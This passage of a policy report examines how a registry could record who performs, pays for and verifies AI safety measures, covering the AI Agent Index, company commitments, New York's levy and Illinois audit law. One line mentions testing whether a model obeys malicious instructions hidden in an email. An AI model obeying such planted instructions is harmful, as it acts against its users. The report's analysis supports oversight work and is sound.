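The eight-field form would require a new entry as soon as the model changed. But members might leave a voluntary registry if they had to file after every small update, so it would need a clear threshold for new entries, such as a new model version or a new company running the filter.

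### Thirty agents and three model families

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used or prominent agents, which researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other universities chose from 95 candidates rather than relying on companies to come forward. To qualify, a product had to be available to the public, handle general tasks, and choose and use tools with little supervision. The bank's chatbot would not qualify because it only answers questions about one business.

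Staufer and colleagues divided the work by subject, so one annotator might judge the safety fields for all 30 products. This made the answers more consistent. Another author then reviewed each answer. The team found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields and settled them by discussion. They also used a language model to look for errors, but did not test the agents.

"None found" meant that no public information was found, and "None" meant that something had been confirmed not to exist. The registry form similarly has separate answers for "unknown" and "none".

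The researchers found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety-related fields (56%), compared with 92 of its 1,110 other fields (about 8%). Only four products had published safety evaluations specific to the agent. When the researchers asked companies to check their entries, 23% sent some kind of response.

An empty field shows only that nothing was public, so some of these companies may have run tests and kept the results private.

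Nearly all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families, so a registry could record much of the upstream safety work once and link it to many products. Suppose 27 agents were split evenly among three model versions, one from each family, and each model provider performed four safety functions. The registry would hold 108 entries if each agent's developer filed the upstream work separately, but only 12 entries and 27 links if the providers filed it.

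Links would also keep readers from overcounting tests. If all 27 developers cited their model provider's test for dangerous abilities, a reader might count 27 separate tests when there had been only three. But a mistake in one provider's entry would affect nine products at once. Some products would also need more than one link, since a developer can use two model families in the same product, as Reachly does.

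Testing a model cannot replace every test of the agent built on it. A provider might test whether its model follows malicious instructions hidden in an email. If a developer then gives an agent built on that model permission to delete messages from a customer's inbox, someone needs to test how the agent uses it. The index deliberately recorded information about agents and left out features of the underlying models. An agent's evaluation field can therefore be blank even when its model was well tested, but the blank still indicates a lack of public evidence about the agent.

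The index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025. Of the 30 products, 24 had launched or received major agent features in the previous two years, so many have probably changed again. The researchers accept corrections through an online form. After the 2024 edition, they substantially changed the selection rules and fields and covered fewer products in more depth. This makes the two editions difficult to compare and of little use for testing whether developers cut back on safety measures when their model providers do more.

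### Scoring companies on their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies had published about promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The promises included testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls.

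The researchers broke eight broad commitments into 30 questions. For example, the commitment on testing became separate questions about internal testers, external testers and the risks they covered. A company scored 1 on a question if its public documents showed that it had kept that part of the commitment, and 0 otherwise. The method followed the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of how much developers of large models disclose.

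The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Apple had less time than the others, because it signed in July 2024 and the researchers counted only documents published by the end of that year.

The three questions on protecting model weights covered cybersecurity, detection of insider threats and limits on which employees had access. The companies averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, therefore averaged about 54%.

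A zero could mean that a company did little to protect its weights, or that it had good protections but did not disclose them for security reasons. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A zero could also mean that the question barely applied to the company. Scale AI, one of the 11, is best known for preparing training data for other companies, yet its score looks the same as that of a model developer with poor security.

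Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to particular companies or layers of the supply chain. For a registry, that would mean asking the company that holds a model's weights who protects them, and letting other companies answer "not applicable". If the developer keeps its weights on a cloud provider's machines, both companies would need to answer, because an attacker could reach the weights through either.

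They also suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done and what they changed because of the promise. The changes would be especially informative, because a company that already hired outside testers in 2022 could keep a 2023 promise to do so without spending any more on safety. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary reporting scheme since February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers.

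### Building a map from the news

Cen and colleagues automated most of the data collection for their map of the AI supply chain, which makes it easier to update than an index filled in by hand. Their program starts with 36 model providers and runs eight Google searches on each for every month since November 2022. The searches use words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", both across the web and on three news sites, and return at most 60 results per provider per month.

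The program downloads the pages it can reach, and a language model reads each one twice. It extracts pairs of organisations, describes how they are related and records the supporting evidence. Further steps label each relationship by type, status and part of the AI industry. Readers can trace each relationship back to the original article.

The map's search terms are better suited to finding business deals than safety work. A bank and a cloud provider may well issue a press release about a new partnership, but they probably won't issue one when the provider starts filtering the bank's chatbot.

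However, the map already has a label for evaluation relationships and another for safety, and the researchers designed the program so that others can easily add search terms. Someone could rerun it with terms such as "red team", "audit" and "safety test" to list which evaluators have publicly tested which companies' models, with a source for each. This is probably the easiest way to start filling in the performer field for outside testing, although it would miss confidential tests and most of what companies do themselves.

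Old relationships can look current in the dataset. One entry describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while another describes OpenAI as offering its models on Google Cloud. The map marks both as established because the status reflects what was true when the article came out. Later news coverage may not correct this, since companies are more eager to announce new partnerships than the end of old ones.

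Coverage is also uneven. The searches are in English, use San Francisco as their location and start from large model providers. For most of their analysis, the researchers drop organisations that appear fewer than three times, which reduces the map from about 9,700 organisations to 4,520. This removes some of the language model's mistakes, but could also remove a small evaluator that appeared in a single announcement. The public dataset keeps these organisations, so it is a better starting point for finding evaluators, though its entries need checking against the linked articles.

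### Paying for upkeep

In April 2025, the security industry's shared catalogue of software flaws nearly lost its funding, which depended on a single US government contract. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives publicly known flaws standard numbers, so that companies around the world can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, the non-profit that runs it, warned that the contract would expire the next day, and the government's cybersecurity agency extended it at the last minute.

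A registry that issued numbers for model versions would face the same risk. Cloud providers, application developers and banks would cite those numbers in their entries. If its funding ran out, old entries would still make sense for a while, but new models would have no number, so the products that changed most often would lose their links first.

STAR gets some of its money from the companies that use it. The Cloud Security Alliance charges companies of any size $595 for automated scoring, which is free for its corporate members. Companies seeking certification pay the alliance a certificate fee on top of the auditor's bill, with a 20% discount for members. These fees make STAR less dependent on a government contract, but they also give the alliance a reason to keep its customers happy. If it added a question about who pays for each filter and a tenth of the listed companies left, the alliance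 would find it harder than a regulator would to decide that the answers were worth the loss, because it depends partly on fees.

The academic records stay current only if researchers keep updating them. The commitments study stops at the end of 2024, and updating it would mean going through hundreds of documents again. The supply chain map needs less human work, but it still uses a search service and a commercial language model, and someone has to fix the program when websites change.

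A registry could reduce these risks by using public money for the numbers and the basic database, which everyone needs, and charging fees for optional extras such as automated scoring. The registry could also let anyone download its public entries, as Cen and colleagues already do with their dataset. If the operator closed, another organisation could continue from the last copy, although it would still need the companies to keep filing.

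## Recording who pays for safety measures

Among the government filings, only the EU banks' supplier register includes costs, and it gives the price of a whole contract rather than the price of each safety function. A registry of safety functions would need to record costs for each function and trace money through several firms without counting it twice. That money can come from a firm's own budget, the prices customers pay their suppliers, fees to evaluators, levies, public institutes or donations.

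### What laboratories disclose

AI laboratories publish shares of computing more readily than spending figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, covers how the company divides its computing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research driven by AI itself, the share was about 12%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and regards computing as an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people.

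It isn't clear what the figures include. Mint and Business Today describe the computing as going to safety work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the same post, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes it as going to safety monitoring, which is much narrower. A registry that asked for "safety computing" without defining it would probably get both kinds of answer.

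Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's share prospectus that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, safety computing would have cost roughly $360 million. This estimate could easily be wrong by a wide margin, because the sample week fell just after that half-year and may not have been typical, and the $5.93 billion may cover more than Anthropic counts as research and development. The estimate also leaves out salaries.

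The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the draft of that prospectus did not disclose Anthropic's spending on safety research and described the returns on it as unclear. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* takes a total headcount of about 5,300 from the public version, but that figure doesn't show how many of those people work on safety.

OpenAI has published a figure of about 20% for the computing that safety monitoring adds to the work it monitors, which Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its research and development computing, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic. If a task takes 100 units of computing and monitoring adds 20, monitoring makes up about 17% of the task's total. Its share of OpenAI's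 total computing could be much smaller if other tasks need less monitoring.

Pledges are weaker evidence than either figure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company had never delivered that share. A registry should therefore ask firms for their spending over a past period rather than their planned spending.

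The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties. Its July 2025 chapter on safety and security asks companies that sign it to give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. Senior management must oversee this. Each company decides the amounts, and the code does not ask for a published budget, so the EU's AI Office could learn who is responsible for a risk without learning what the company spends on it.

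### Suppliers' prices and evaluators' fees

Some safety measures have a public price. In 2025, AWS charged $0.15 per 1,000 text units for the content filters in Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filtering service. One unit holds up to 1,000 characters, so filtering a million short replies would cost about $150. OpenAI lets developers use its moderation model, which flags harmful text, for free, so OpenAI pays for a safety function that the developer performs.

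Even a public price does not show what the supplier spends. AWS's price has to cover computing, staff and profit, and the company does not publish the breakdown. To calculate what a customer spends, one also needs to know how much it used the service, which its bill should show but an outsider cannot see.

Less is public about outside testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest, but a search in late 2026 found no published fee for this work or for any other evaluation of a frontier model.

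An evaluator may receive more from a developer in free model access or computing than in cash. The form should record access and computing too, because an evaluator that depends on a developer's support has a reason to keep the developer happy.

### New York's levy on large developers

New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of running its AI register. Under section 1428 of the New York State Senate's published text, the Department of Financial Services must charge them "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share.

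"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the statute does not specify in proportion to what. The definitions in section 1420 do not explain the "required share" either. A late-November compliance guide from National Law Review notes that developers will have to make these payments but gives no amount or formula, and a search found no rule that sets one.

The choice could matter a great deal to a smaller developer. In an invented example, suppose the state's costs were $3 million a year and three developers had revenues of $60 billion, $39 billion and $1 billion. The last column splits $1.2 million of the costs equally and the other $1.8 million by revenue.

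| Developer's revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Part equal, part by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,480,000 |
| $39 billion | $1,000,000 | $1,170,000 | $1,102,000 |
| $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $30,000 | $418,000 |

The department already uses a mixed formula to bill virtual currency companies. Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023) dates the announcement of the billing rule to 17 April 2023. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, each company's bill combines a charge for the baseline cost of examinations with a supervisory charge. The department sorts companies into small, medium and large by how much currency they hold for customers and how many New York transactions they handle. It sends four estimated bills a year, then a final one that corrects for actual costs.

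An AI version would need its own measure of size. Revenue is the obvious choice because the law already uses it to decide which developers count as large. But that test includes affiliates' revenue, so a company that earned most of its money from advertising could pay a large share even if few people in New York used its model. Counting only revenue from AI would avoid this, but the department would have to decide how much of a search engine's revenue comes from its AI.

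The enacted text is also unclear about the penalty for not paying. The office may charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the original bill or the same sum again on top of it. The daily fine does not cover unpaid bills, although Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, which analysed the amendments before they passed, describes fines starting at $1,000 a day for developers that do not pay. One lawyer quoted in that analysis expected the department to enforce its filing and fee requirements vigorously.

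The levy pays for the state's supervision, and a registry should record it that way. If DIGIT, the office that runs the register, spent $3 million, its entry would show that cost once and name the developers as the source. If a developer also listed its $1 million share as safety spending, the total would count that money twice.

### The state's evaluation centre

New York has funded outside testing separately. On 10 November 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers will test whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results. According to The Paypers, the centre will also work with DIGIT to review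 the safety frameworks developers submit.

The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. According to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, a copy of the governor's announcement, $30 million comes from a group of donors led by Tom Secunda, co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million is a capital investment from SUNY. Capital usually pays for buildings and equipment that last for years, so the total is a poor guide to the centre's yearly budget. Spread evenly over ten years, the whole sum would be $5.5 million a year.

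The centre will also use computers from Empire AI, a partnership of universities, the state and private funders. ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026) puts Empire AI's backing at about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. Adding that $500 million to the centre's $55 million would greatly overstate the money for safety testing, because Empire AI also supports other research. Suppose the centre used computing that cost Empire AI a hypothetical $1 million to supply. Splitting that cost in proportion to Empire AI's funding would attribute $680,000 to public money and $320,000 to private sources.

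"A group of donors" is too vague for a registry entry, because a reader would want to know whether any large donor also owned part of a company that the centre tests. Secunda's role as chair of Empire AI's board is public, and an entry could show it next to his gift. The entry could set a threshold for naming donors, such as 5% of the total, so that the centre would not have to list every small donor.

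This funding does not buy access to companies' systems. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models. A developer might spend less on its own test and find more, because its staff can examine the model before release.

The levy could eventually pay for some of the centre's work. If DIGIT hired the centre to review safety frameworks, it might count the fee as a cost of administering the law and pass it on to developers. No public document shows that the state plans to do this, but a registry should be able to record a centre that gets money from donors, the state and the companies it reviews.

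The figures found for the six routes are in different units, so nobody can add them up to get total spending on AI safety.

| Route | Public figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's own budget | About 6% of Anthropic's research and development computing in one week of July 2026 | Salaries and the sum of money |
| Prices paid to suppliers | $0.15 per 1,000 text units for AWS's content filters in 2025 | The supplier's cost and the customer's use |
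| Fees to evaluators | None found for frontier models | Everything, including free access and computing |
| Levies | None found for New York's AI levy | The total and each developer's share |
| Public institutes | $25 million from SUNY for the New York centre | Spending in each year |
| Donations | $30 million for the same centre | Each donor's share |

### One filter with two costs

Even if every firm published its spending in dollars, adding the sums could give the wrong total. Suppose the bank pays its cloud provider $50,000 a year to filter the chatbot's replies, and the filter costs the provider $30,000 to run. (All figures for the bank's chatbot are invented.) If each firm reports what it spent, the registry shows $80,000 of spending on one filter. But the bank's $50,000 already covers the provider's $30,000, with $20,000 left over for the provider's other expenses and profit.

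It is better to record the cost once, in the entry of the firm that does the work. The cloud provider would report $30,000 and name the bank in a separate field as the source of funds. The bank would report only its own extra costs, such as $4,000 of staff time spent setting up the filter. The total would be $34,000.

Each firm would also report a number it can find in its own accounts. The bank knows that it paid $50,000, and the provider knows its computing bill. The provider doesn't know how long the bank's engineers spent on the settings. The bank doesn't know what the filter costs to run, so if it had to report that cost, it could only guess or copy the price from its invoice.

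The source field can list more than one name. If the provider charged only $10,000 for the same filter, the bank would be the source of $10,000 and the provider of the other $20,000. If the filter came free with hosting, the provider would have to decide whether the bank had paid for it through a higher hosting fee. A workable rule is to name the bank if the contract includes a charge for the filter, and otherwise to write "provider, possibly recovered through hosting fees". This is less precise than giving a split, but it avoids inventing one.

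Subcontractors need similar treatment. Suppose $12,000 of the provider's $30,000 goes to a firm whose staff review difficult replies. If that firm files its own entry, the provider should report $18,000 and link to that entry for the rest. If the firm does not file, the provider should report the full $30,000. National statistics offices avoid the same kind of double counting when they measure an economy by subtracting what a bakery spends on flour from the value of its bread.

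The field should name the last organisation that chose to spend the money, which here is the bank, and not trace the funds any further. The bank might recover its $50,000 through higher account charges, and a loss-making model provider might pay for safeguards with its investors' money. Tracing every dollar back to an account holder or shareholder would take a great deal of work, and regulators would learn little from it about who decides how much safety work to buy.

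### Dividing a developer's shared costs

The cost of the bank's filter belongs to one product, but a model provider's safeguards protect thousands of products. Suppose the provider spends $20 million a year to train its model to refuse dangerous requests and to test the result. If the provider divides that cost by usage, a bank that accounts for 0.1% of the model's use has a share of $20,000. If it divides the cost by revenue and the same bank brings in 0.5% of its revenue, the bank's share is $100,000.

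Both calculations are correct. The bank might pay more per reply than other customers because its contract includes faster service or technical support. Measuring by use seems fairer if harm can happen in any conversation, while revenue better reflects who is paying the provider. A share close to zero could also be justified, since the provider would still have to spend almost all of the $20 million if the bank left.

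Letting each customer choose the method would make things worse. The bank might report $100,000 to show how much it supports safety, and a customer with high use and a low price might choose the other method for the same reason. The customers' shares would then add up to more than the $20 million the provider spent. If they all chose the smaller number to avoid attention, the shares would add up to less.

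The provider should therefore report the $20 million once, for the model, and link that entry to the products that use it. A researcher estimating the bank's share could base the figure on use, revenue or both, and state which. Customers would not need to report their shares, and some could not calculate them. For example, a bank that buys a model through a cloud service may not know the provider's total revenue or use.

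The provider's own total can involve similar choices. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. If the same chips train a model in the morning and test its safety in the afternoon, the split depends on whether the company measures hours, electricity or processing. A registry could ask each firm to name its method and keep using it, so that a change in the numbers would be more likely to reflect a change in the work. The registry would not have to decide which method is best.

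If the bank pays in December for filtering throughout the following year, the registry should record the cost under the following year. Otherwise, an analyst might think the bank had doubled its spending one year and stopped the next.

### Work that also improves the product

A lot of safety work would be worth doing for other reasons. A chatbot that invents fewer interest rates is safer for customers and also more useful. Counting all accuracy work as safety spending would include almost any improvement to the model, but excluding it entirely would leave out one of the main ways the bank can protect borrowers.

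One option is to count only the extra cost, the spending that the firm would not have made without the safety purpose. This is sensible in principle but hard to check. The bank could claim that it tested answers about loans only for safety, and nobody could observe what it would have done otherwise.

It would be easier for firms to label each function "safety only" or "mixed" and report its whole cost either way. If the bank spent $10,000 on checking whether the chatbot helped scammers (safety only) and $40,000 on testing its answers about loans (mixed), the registry would show safety spending of between $10,000 and $50,000. That range is wide, but readers couldn't tell from a single figure of $30,000 how much of it came from the bank's own judgement.

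The function list could settle some cases in advance. Testing whether a model will help with weapons would always be "safety only", and general accuracy training would always be "mixed". Monitoring is harder to classify. Anthropic's system for checking what its AI agents do could prevent harm to other companies, but it could also stop an agent from deleting Anthropic's work. "Mixed" would therefore fit it better than "safety only", even though most people would call it a safety measure.

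### Cheaper work can be better work

Spending is a poor measure of effectiveness. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine AI agents worked on a safety research problem. The agents used about $18,000 of computing over 800 combined hours and recovered 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

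A registry that measured staff time would show the human attempt as the larger investment, although it achieved much less, while one that measured computing would show the agents' attempt as larger. The demonstration shows how much the choice of measure can matter, but it is weak evidence about safety work in general because it covers a single task and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its agents do good research.

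Falling prices cause a similar problem over time. Anthropic claims that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of each task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. If a firm used the older model to screen conversations for $100,000 a year, the same screening might now cost $60,000. The registry would show a cut in safety spending even if the firm screened every conversation as carefully as before. If the registry also recorded the amount of work, such as the number of conversations screened, readers would be less likely to mistake lower prices for less safety work.

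Published totals could also give firms bad incentives. If newspapers ranked banks by safety spending, a bank would look better for buying an expensive filter than for finding a cheap one that worked as well. Costs are still worth collecting, because they help show who pays for safety measures and whether one firm cuts back when another does more. A registry should list them next to test results and never use them as a score.

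### Payments to American doctors

Under a law passed in 2010, makers of drugs and medical devices in the United States must report most payments and gifts they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. The federal agency that runs the Medicare health programme publishes the reports every year in a large database called Open Payments.

Each entry lists the company, the recipient, the amount, the date and usually the related drug or device. Separate fields record the form of the payment, such as cash, shares or goods, and its nature, such as consulting, travel, meals or royalties. A safety registry could use the same two fields for payments to evaluators. Readers could then distinguish free computing from a developer, which would be a payment in kind for testing, from a cash donation to the evaluator's general funds.

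The company that pays files the report, and the recipient can challenge it before the public sees it. Doctors and hospitals have 45 days to review the entries about them, and companies then have another 15 days to make corrections. If the two sides still disagree, the agency publishes the company's version and marks it as disputed, without deciding who is right.

The same process could work for the bank's filter. After the cloud provider named the bank as the source of funds, the bank would have 45 days to object, perhaps because its contract described the filter as free. A disputed entry would still be useful because it would show that the two firms disagreed about who was paying, and the registry's staff would not need to read the contract.

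When the agency published its first data in September 2014, it removed the recipients' names from about 40% of the records because it could not reliably match those records to the right people. Near-duplicate names are less common among companies than among doctors, but many companies have subsidiaries with similar names. Requiring a legal entity identifier from the first filing would prevent many of these matching problems.

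Publication seems to have changed payments only slightly. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) found that publication reduced payments by about 2% on average. The reduction was smaller for heavily marketed drugs and for doctors who had already received the most money, and some payments rose. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) found that where public disclosure was new, people trusted their own doctors less afterwards, whether or not those doctors had taken any money.

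Researchers have benefited more from the database than patients have. DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched its entries to Medicare prescriptions and found that doctors who had accepted even one meal from a drug's maker, typically worth less than $20, prescribed that drug more often. The study could not prove that the meals were the cause, since companies may invite doctors who already like their products. Studying the question on that scale required both a public record of the payments and a separate record of what the doctors prescribed.

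For AI, the Open Payments design works best for payments between organisations, such as an evaluator's fee, a grant or a donation. These payments have a date, an amount and a recipient who can object to a mistake. A developer's spending on its own safeguards has no recipient to check it, and the amount depends on how the developer divides the costs of shared computing and staff between safety and other work. A registry could therefore start by publishing payments to evaluators, which are few and currently almost never made public, and collect internal costs later, labelled as estimates.

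## Checking entries and discouraging false reports

Firms would describe their own safety work in a registry, and some would have reasons to exaggerate it, leave it out or blame a supplier. In 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires outside audits of the largest AI developers, and California passed one that regulates AI auditors. Two older disclosure schemes, for hiring software and medical trials, give some idea of how many organisations comply when enforcement is weak.

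### Four ways to check one filter

Suppose the bank had bought its chatbot from a software company instead of building it. The software company is then the application developer, and it files an entry saying it filters the chatbot's replies for scams. The registry could accept the company's word, ask for documents, require an outside audit, or have someone test the chatbot.

The company's statement shows only that a named company claimed, on a certain date, to do the work. The bank can hold the company to that claim. But the filter may not exist, or it may run on the bank's website and not in its phone app.

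Documents can show that the filter ran. If the company's log for October lists 250,000 checked replies and the bank's records show that the chatbot sent 400,000, 150,000 replies went out unchecked. This comparison takes little work, but it needs a number from a second firm. The log doesn't show whether the filter recognised the scams it examined, and a dishonest company could submit a log from another customer's product.

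An outside auditor can look at a whole year, interview the engineers, find out who can switch the filter off, and choose which records to inspect. But auditors usually check only a sample. If the filter was off for five days in the year and the auditor inspected 25 days chosen at random, the auditor would have about a 70% chance of missing all five. An auditor may also confirm that the company followed its procedure without checking whether the procedure stops scams.

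A tester could answer that last question directly by asking the chatbot for 300 scam messages and counting how many it writes. If it writes none, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than about 1% of similar requests. A chatbot that received 10,000 such requests a year might still fail on as many as 100. The result applies only to the version and kind of request tested.

A direct test of a chatbot is poor evidence of who performs a safety measure, since any of several safeguards may have made the chatbot refuse. To isolate the software company's filter, the tester would need a copy of the chatbot with that filter switched off. An ordinary log could be better evidence for the performer field than a test.

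The registry should list the checks completed on each entry, with their dates, rather than combine them into a single grade. It could ask for a statement and documents with every entry and run expensive checks only on a sample. If a test cost $5,000, testing 1,000 entries would cost $5 million, while testing a random 50 would cost $250,000.

### Keeping the evidence in a safety case

The evidence for one filter could include logs, audit reports and test results from several firms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes organising such material into safety cases, which consist of claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. For the filter, the claim might be that the chatbot rarely helps scammers. The argument would be that the filter checks every reply and catches nearly all the harmful ones. The logs would support the first part of that argument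 and the test results would support the second, so a reader can easily see if either is missing.

The proposal has three parts. Developers would use a "builder" to assemble the case and update it after each round of testing. A government body or accredited outsider would use a "validator" to check that the case is complete, that the evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. A registry would store the verified versions so that oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. In the eight-field form, the evidence field could link to the stored case.

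Like any entry, a stored case can go out of date when a model provider updates the model the product uses. The registry could mark every linked case for review when the provider files a new version.

Writing and validating a full case for every small chatbot would not be worth the effort. Full cases are better suited to model providers and the developers of high-risk products, such as loan systems.

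### Why firms might misreport, and what would stop them

A company can gain customers by claiming a safety measure it doesn't perform. Suppose running the filter properly costs the software company $50,000 a year. If the registry tests 5% of entries each year, detects every false entry it tests, and fines the company $100,000, the expected fine for lying is only $5,000 a year. To make lying cost more than filtering, the registry would have to raise the fine above $1 million or test more than half the entries each year.

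Publishing failed tests would help discourage false reports. If a published failure also lost the company a $2 million contract, its expected loss would rise by $100,000, which alone is more than the filter costs. But a mistaken result could ruin an honest company, so the registry would need to pay for a second test before publishing a failure.

Honest companies may worry about lawsuits. In the bank's hypothetical entries, nobody tests the chatbot's answers about loans. That entry would help a borrower who sued over bad advice, so the bank's lawyers might prefer the answer "unknown".

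A safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions, could reduce this fear. Courts would not treat a truthful entry made on time as proof of negligence, although the borrower could still prove the lack of testing in other ways. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

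Injured customers would suffer much of the harm because they would lose a convenient piece of evidence. A bank could also declare a gap and then leave it open for years. The protection could expire after six months to give the bank a reason to fix the problem.

Third, a firm may be tempted to name a supplier as the firm responsible. If the software company wrote that the cloud provider ran the filter, the registry could ask the provider to confirm it. The provider would probably object, since it would not want to answer for work it never agreed to do. This check works much less well when both firms benefit from the same false entry. For example, the bank may want to show its regulator that the chatbot has a filter, while the software company wants to keep the bank as a customer.

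Cross-checks also take time. A cloud provider with 10,000 customers could receive 10,000 requests, though it could answer many at once by filing its standard terms. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. Businesses could use that review to add a clause requiring each side to confirm the other's registry entries.

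Some firms might split themselves or their models to stay below a legal threshold. A developer with $600 million in revenue could divide into two companies with $300 million each. Another could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual limit of 10^26, and then improve it with 2 × 10^25 more.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, blocks both moves. It adds together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, and it counts later training towards the computing threshold. But a company is an affiliate only if it controls the developer, is controlled by it or has the same controlling owner, so a developer wouldn't have to count the revenue of a rich investor that doesn't control it. Enforcing these rules takes staff who can trace ownership and check computing records, and a registry of application developers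 would need them too.

Finally, a company may stay silent because its competitors do. If one bank reports that nobody tests its loan advice and nine others report nothing, the honest bank will look like the worst of the ten. This may partly explain why only 23% of companies responded to the AI agent index. A common legal deadline would remove the disadvantage of reporting first.

Where no law sets a deadline, a large customer, such as a city government buying chatbots, could require complete entries in its contracts. If an entry cost a supplier $5,000 to prepare, that would be 0.25% of a $2 million contract but 25% of a $20,000 one, so small contracts should be exempt. The city would also have to read the entries, or suppliers would soon learn that it accepted any completed form.

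### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had also wanted audits in the California and New York laws, but neither final law included them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

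Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a transparency report with each new model. If the developer committed in its framework to running four tests before release, the auditor would check that it ran all four. The auditor would not have to decide whether they were the right tests, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

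The audits also cover only companies that train frontier models. The software company that sold the bank its chatbot has never trained one, so nobody would audit its filter.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, name everyone who worked on the audit and list their conflicts of interest.

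The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A registry could use these to fill in the performer, the evidence and the date for each audit. The payer would be clear too, but the Act doesn't require anyone to disclose the fee.

A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty with the same limits as New York's, up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report violations to the state without retaliation, and they may know about a false statement long before an auditor arrives.

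### When a company chooses its own auditor

Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

These rules do not address an auditor's hope of being hired again. Suppose an audit brings in $2 million a year and the auditor expects to keep the client for five years. If the developer dropped the auditor over a critical report in the first year, the auditor would lose the $8 million it expected from the next four, even though the developer had paid the first fee in full and broken no rule.

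An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict can have large effects. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

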